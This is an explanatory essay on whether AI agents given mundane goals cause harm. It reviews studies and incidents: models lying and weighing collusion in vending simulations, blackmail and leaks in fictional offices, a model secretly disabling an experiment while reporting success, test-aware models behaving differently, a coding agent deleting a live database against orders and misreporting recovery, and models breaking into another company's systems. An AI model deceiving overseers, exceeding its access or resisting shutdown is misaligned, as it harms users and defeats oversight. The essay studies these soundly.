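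None of this was necessary for success, since the model with the highest balance was the one that never lied. Better conduct also doesn't explain every low score. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes a model that dropped most of its predecessors' bad habits and earned less, but did much better when its operators had it reason more briefly. The suggested explanation is that long reasoning filled its memory and made it forget things. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. Models with the same instructions and opportunities behaved very differently, which suggests that their training matters at least as much as the goal.

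The lies can also be overinterpreted. People selling snacks bluff about rival quotes too, and a model that learned from human writing could have picked up the habit without working out for itself that deception is profitable. The instructions encourage lying by making the bank balance the only thing that counts. Andon Labs gave every model the same open-ended goal, so the results don't show whether a target of, say, $1,000 would have led to fewer lies. They also can't show how far a model would go with more power, because the simulation offers little beyond emails, orders and prices.

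### Passing the butter

Andon Labs' other test closely resembles the toast problem. In *Butter-Bench* (2025), a language model controls a robot that must deliver butter to someone who asks for it. The model takes photographs, reads a map, sends the robot to chosen coordinates and exchanges messages with people on Slack, an office chat service. To succeed, it has to understand what people expect of it and make sensible assumptions about the physical world. The name comes from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, in which a robot is dismayed to learn that its only purpose is to pass butter, a reaction similar to the boredom people expect of a clever machine told to make toast.

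In Andon Labs' robot tests in October 2025, the best model scored 40 per cent, while people averaged 95. Andon Labs says its robot could solve maths problems that nobody in the office could, but kept driving off the stairs when asked to clean. The tests predate every model in the vending table, so they are a poor guide to what current models could do with a robot.

These tests show that treating capability as a single quantity can be misleading. The same system can be superhuman at algebra and very bad at fetching butter. Such a robot won't protect its butter supply from interference, because it can't manage an ordinary delivery. Its failure is therefore no evidence about what a more competent robot would choose to do. An incompetent robot can also be a hazard itself, for example if it falls down the stairs.

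### Losing hold of the goal

Unlike the paperclip maximiser, which never wavers, language models may drift from their goals. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues found this weakness in a simulated investment firm. They told an agent either to maximise the firm's profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They then pushed it towards the other goal with news articles and emails from unhappy staff and investors, none of which directly told it to change its goal.

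They measured drift by comparing each run with one in which nobody applied pressure:

drift = share of budget spent on the right stocks without pressure − share with pressure

An agent that put 80 per cent of its budget into suitable stocks when left alone and 60 per cent under pressure would score 0.2. Negative differences counted as zero. With a prompt that only stated the profit goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93, so emails about the climate were enough to make a profit-seeking agent abandon much of its job. Agents also drifted in the other direction. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in the hardest setting.

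Arike and colleagues also looked for a more worrying kind of drift, in which a means turns into an end. They told some agents to maximise profits for a while as a step towards cutting emissions. Once the fund had reached the required size, the agent was supposed to return to cutting emissions by selling its stocks in polluting companies. Longer periods of profit-seeking led to more drift in all four models. Part of this was inertia, because an agent could get a high drift score just by failing to sell. A toast robot with the same weakness might spend a month stocking up on bread and then carry on out of habit after it had enough, even if it did not value bread for its own sake.

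The experiments suggest a cause of this sort. As the record grew longer, the agents became more prone to continuing whatever pattern it contained. All four models date from 2024, and the vending results suggest that newer ones stay on task far longer. That makes them more useful and more like the persistent agents Omohundro had in mind.

### When someone stands in the way

In 2025 Anthropic and its collaborators placed models from several companies in fictional offices, gave them ordinary business goals such as promoting American industry, and let them read the company's email. In some versions the company's new plans conflicted with the model's goal, and in others the company was about to replace the model. Either situation led some models to blackmail an employee or leak documents. When the researchers removed both, the harmful behaviour almost disappeared.

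The goal's subject matter can't explain that difference, because the dangerous and safe versions used the same harmless assignment. They differed in whether the model had an obstacle to overcome. The scenarios also left the model few good alternatives to causing harm, as in the versions of *Instrumental Choices* where only the shortcut would work.

Later training made a large difference. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the original experiments, reports that Anthropic has made substantial progress on the blackmail tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) describes some of that work. Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved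 the test results but not the results of separate audits. A developer who trained a toast robot only to leave its plug alone might therefore get a robot that does so but still misbehaves in other ways.

The 2026 follow-up found new failures in which the model was not motivated by its assigned task. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, and in several runs it secretly disabled the experiment while reporting that everything had gone well. An agent can evidently go wrong without single-minded devotion to a trivial goal. Concern for something beyond the task, which people might hope would restrain a toast-making robot, can also lead a model to deceive the people it works for.

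### Narrow training and narrow goals

People who say that a machine "only makes toast" may be assuming that training on one small task affects only that task. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans tested this assumption with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or betray the other, and betraying a cooperative partner scores highest. They trained a language model to maximize its score over repeated rounds against a cooperative opponent, and it learned to betray.

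The researchers then gave the model tests unrelated to the game. These included a questionnaire on narcissism and the Dictator Game, in which a player decides how to split something with a person who has no say. The model was consistently more selfish than it had been before the training.

The training was narrow, but the system was a general language model, and the game changed how it used its other abilities. Narrow training therefore does not guarantee a narrow system or a narrow goal. A household robot trained only to take the last slice of bread before its owner could might also start taking more of the butter. But this game rewarded selfishness, and the result gives no reason to think that training a robot to brown bread evenly would have the same effect. Kutasov and colleagues' training on ethical advice was also narrow, and it improved the models' own behaviour as well as their advice.

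### Tests that models recognise

All these experiments put models in invented situations, often ones that researchers had adjusted until something went wrong. Lynch and colleagues say that they were searching for failures. They ran each scenario 20 times per model, which is enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not to rank models by how often it does. A low rate for one model might only mean that the researchers hadn't found a version of the scenario that would trigger the behaviour. Nobody can estimate the expected harm by multiplying such rates by the number of agents in use.

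Comparisons within a test are more informative, because the artificial setting is the same in both versions. Adding an obstacle or making a shortcut necessary changed what models did, and the invented office alone can't explain the change. But this reasoning assumes that a model responds to both versions as equally real, and recent models often treat a scenario as a possible test.

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, recognised the vending-machine test and recalled details from the paper describing it, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' findings. When a supplier went bankrupt, the model suspected a set-up, and it thought customers' complaints were test questions. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, haggled weakly, and came twelfth.

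A model can also look more honest when it suspects it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that adding one line saying the environment was part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating on a task with a tempting shortcut from 34 to 7 per cent. The same line barely changed the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, so its good behaviour may have been limited to obvious traps.

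Anthropic's own audits found something similar. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, during simulated conversations. In 43 per cent of them, the model's belief that it was in a test appeared to shape one of its choices, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't say whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

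A model that thinks it is being graded may behave unusually well. But one that thinks its suppliers are imaginary may see no harm in lying to them, in which case the vending test would make it look worse than it is. Andon Labs has begun to address this problem with *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models set up real businesses and compete for real profits, but this exposes real customers to whatever the models do.

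## What AI agents have done with ordinary tasks in real use

Before it had models compete for real profits, Andon Labs helped Anthropic set up a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, consisting of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes about a month in the spring of 2025 when Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop. The model was instructed to make a profit by stocking popular products, and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shop.

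This goal was as mundane as making toast and, like the goal in the simulated vending business, it had no upper limit. The agent lost money, mostly because it was too obliging.

### The shop that gave things away

The agent gave discount codes to people who pressed it for them, and gave away goods ranging from a bag of crisps to a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. One employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others followed. The agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, and the shop's steepest loss came when it bought many cubes and then priced them below what it had paid. It also missed an easy profit when someone offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost about $15 online. The agent only promised to keep the request in mind.

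The shop's agent recognised a problem with its discounts but did not fix it, which bears on the belief that a clever machine would understand what people meant. An employee asked why the shop gave Anthropic staff 25 per cent off when they made up 99 per cent of its customers. The agent called this an excellent point and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Poor memory may explain this as well as weak motivation does.

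Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. If so, Claude's habit of pleasing whoever was talking to it often overrode the profit goal in its instructions. In that respect it was very unlike the paperclip maximiser, which pursues only one goal.

The losses were small, but this is weak evidence that a small goal has small effects, because the agent was bad at making money and had few ways to do harm. Its email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs posed as the wholesaler without telling the agent.

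Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The agent now had software for tracking customers, a web browser, and a stock list that showed what it had paid for each item. One of the most useful changes was making it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

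Anthropic and Andon Labs also gave the shopkeeper a boss, a second agent that set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But the boss ran on the same model and had much the same weakness. It approved requests to go easy on customers about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic concedes that the shop may have started making money in spite of the boss. A toast-making robot supervised by a copy of itself would probably have a similar problem.

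Staff kept looking for weaknesses. One persuaded the two agents to agree to a fixed price for onions to be bought months later. They were ready to go ahead, but cancelled the plan when somebody pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire the person who had reported it as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It backed down when a colleague said it had no authority to employ anyone. In both cases the shopkeeper stopped when told, as the politics students expected an agent to do. It lost little by stopping, however, so these cases don't show what it would do if an order to stop meant giving up its main task.

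### Larger shops and bigger budgets

Andon Labs has since given agents more money and more freedom. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease in San Francisco for a shop called Andon Market and gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access. Luna, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to open the shop and make a profit. It designed the brand, commissioned a mural, hired staff and stocked candles, games and books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

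An agent with an open-ended goal and a large budget opened a gift shop, which has lost money. By September 2026 its $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, according to an SFGate article excerpted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Sales fell far short of the cost of running the AI. A Stockholm café run by another agent, Mona, is also unprofitable. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports that the café gets fewer than ten purchases on most days and that Mona's running costs match or exceed the takings on many days. The businesses that models founded for Make Me a Million-Bench have all lost money so far. Andon Labs lists 15 of them, with a combined 12 sales and $2,742 in losses.

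Some of the mistakes show a lack of basic practical sense. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the café's first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When told that nobody could cook them, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, but the staff thought the eggs would explode in it. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the shop floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to pick it up.

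The agents' treatment of people is more relevant to the toaster question, because running a shop affects people as well as the candles it sells. In Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, an employee recalls that Luna didn't tell her it was an AI until near the end of her phone interview, which she found jarring. Luna also watched the shop through security cameras.

But Luna wasn't ruthless in pursuit of profit. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and for months Luna responded with warnings and extra training. It had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs asked it to look up its own rules, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the decision. Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' co-founder, told reporters that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Andon Labs is also the staff's legal employer and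 guarantees their pay, so an unfair decision by Luna could do less damage than in an ordinary shop.

*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a trial in which about 25 Fortune journalists asked an Andon Labs agent to buy conference supplies, then tried to trip it up. The agent refused to buy firearms or marijuana, even after receiving a forged letter on hotel notepaper. It also refused when one journalist asked it to terminate itself and hand control to a human. This last refusal looks at first like the behaviour Omohundro predicted, and Petersson wondered, with a smile, whether it showed a self-preservation instinct.

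A more ordinary explanation is that the person asking was a customer, and a purchasing agent that shut down whenever a customer asked would be useless. A refusal would be more worrying if the request had come from Andon Labs, which was running the trial. The agent later lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before the conference.

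### A deleted database

Coding agents can do more damage than agents that run shops because their users often give them access to live systems. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. By his public account, he had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it.

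The deletion is better explained as a mistake than as single-minded pursuit of the task. Guarding its plug would help the toast robot make toast, but deleting the database did not help finish Lemkin's app. The agent later said it had panicked, but a language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence about the cause.

But error doesn't explain everything, because the agent also acted against a direct instruction to leave things alone. It might have lost track of the instruction, or it might have seen what looked like a fault and kept trying to fix it. It is hard to tell which from a log of its commands. Either way, the case counts against the students' confidence that an agent will stop when told, and against the idea that a routine job can only have routine effects. The size of the loss depended on what the agent could reach, and the same mistake on a copy of the database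 would have done very little damage.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models tasked with scoring well on a computer-security test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers.

*OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that the models were "hyperfocused" and went to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal." If that is right, the case is strong evidence against the belief that a small goal has small effects. Scoring well on a test is about as modest a goal as making a slice of toast, and it didn't require harming anyone. Unlike the AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's office, the models were also capable enough to find a route to their goal that their developers hadn't intended.

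The test was about hacking, however, and OpenAI ran the models without some of their usual safeguards. The politics students were unimpressed for much the same reason. *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked* (Mogull, 2026) makes the related point that the model was pursuing its defined objective and hadn't turned on anybody. This limits what we can learn from the case about an agent with a household errand, which would have no reason to practise hacking and should not have the same freedom to do it. But permission to attack a practice target did not extend to attacking another company.

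In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it at first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue, but later concluded that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". It considers this the most severe activity of this kind it has found from its models so far. This is consistent with Mogull's reading, because a model can pursue exactly the objective it was set and still use means that nobody who set it would have accepted. The stories about toast and paperclips follow the same pattern.

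*The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists several other reasons people gave for playing the case down, including that OpenAI may have set up its test environment badly and that AI systems have been finding odd ways to cheat on benchmarks for years. But the post argues that anyone who calls this something other than a misaligned AI going rogue is missing the point. It is right about the test environment, at least, because a bad setup explains how the models got out but not why they went looking for the answers. The long history of cheating is better evidence that such behaviour is common than that it is harmless.

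The case falls well short of the catastrophes in the thought experiments. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI could still identify the model responsible and control its access, and that a model nobody could find or switch off would be a different and harder problem. There is also no sign that the models were seeking power for later use. Their behavior looks more like the shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*, where agents broke the rules more often when the approved procedure could not succeed. OpenAI has responded partly by expanding training that rewards models for asking for clarification or stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible, as when a toast robot reports that there is no bread.

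A report from the Chinese company Alibaba describes an agent that used the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency during training, although this wasn't part of its task.

### What the cases leave out

The paper didn't show that the agent had mined cryptocurrency to get money for its task, though it called the behaviour "instrumental" and many readers took it for a textbook example of instrumental convergence. The researchers later said that the model had been investigating unusually heavy processor use on a server, and had decided to simulate a cryptocurrency miner as a suspicious process. If that is right, the agent went beyond its instructions but wasn't trying to make money. Outsiders can't check either version without the full logs.

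Dramatic cases also get more attention than dull ones, and the drama can change how people describe them. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) is an entry about Andon Market in a public monitor of AI incidents. Its machine-written summary lists lies about the shop's operations, surveillance of employees, and an attempt, caused by system errors, to hire someone in Afghanistan. But one of the shop's clerks called Luna, the AI manager, a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility when staff needed time off. He also said it was almost as if he ran the shop and the AI had a checklist. Both accounts could be true, but someone who read only the incident entry would imagine a much more sinister shop.

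Andon Labs supplies many of the stories about AI-run businesses. It has reasons to make agents look both worrying and impressive, because it tests models for safety and has begun offering outsiders the platform that runs its own businesses. Petersson told Fortune that he doesn't think humans could do much better than the agent now running the office vending machine, but he also admitted that agents become overwhelmed when they have many jobs at once.

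The largest gap in the evidence is the number of tasks on which nothing went wrong. Incident monitors can count only incidents, and no public data from 2026 appear to compare these with the number of tasks that agents carried out. Twenty serious incidents in a thousand tasks would make agents unusable, while twenty in a billion would make them safer than most human staff, yet both could produce the same headlines. Petersson said that six months after the office vending machine opened, it was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring", and periods like that rarely become case reports.

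Andon Labs partly avoids this problem by publishing results for all 15 of its online businesses, including those that sold nothing. But the figures cover sales and losses, not lies or broken rules. AI companies are better placed to supply the missing number because they can log what their agents do. They would need to report it separately for agents with access to live systems, because millions of uneventful restaurant bookings are little evidence of how risky it is to give an agent control of a database.
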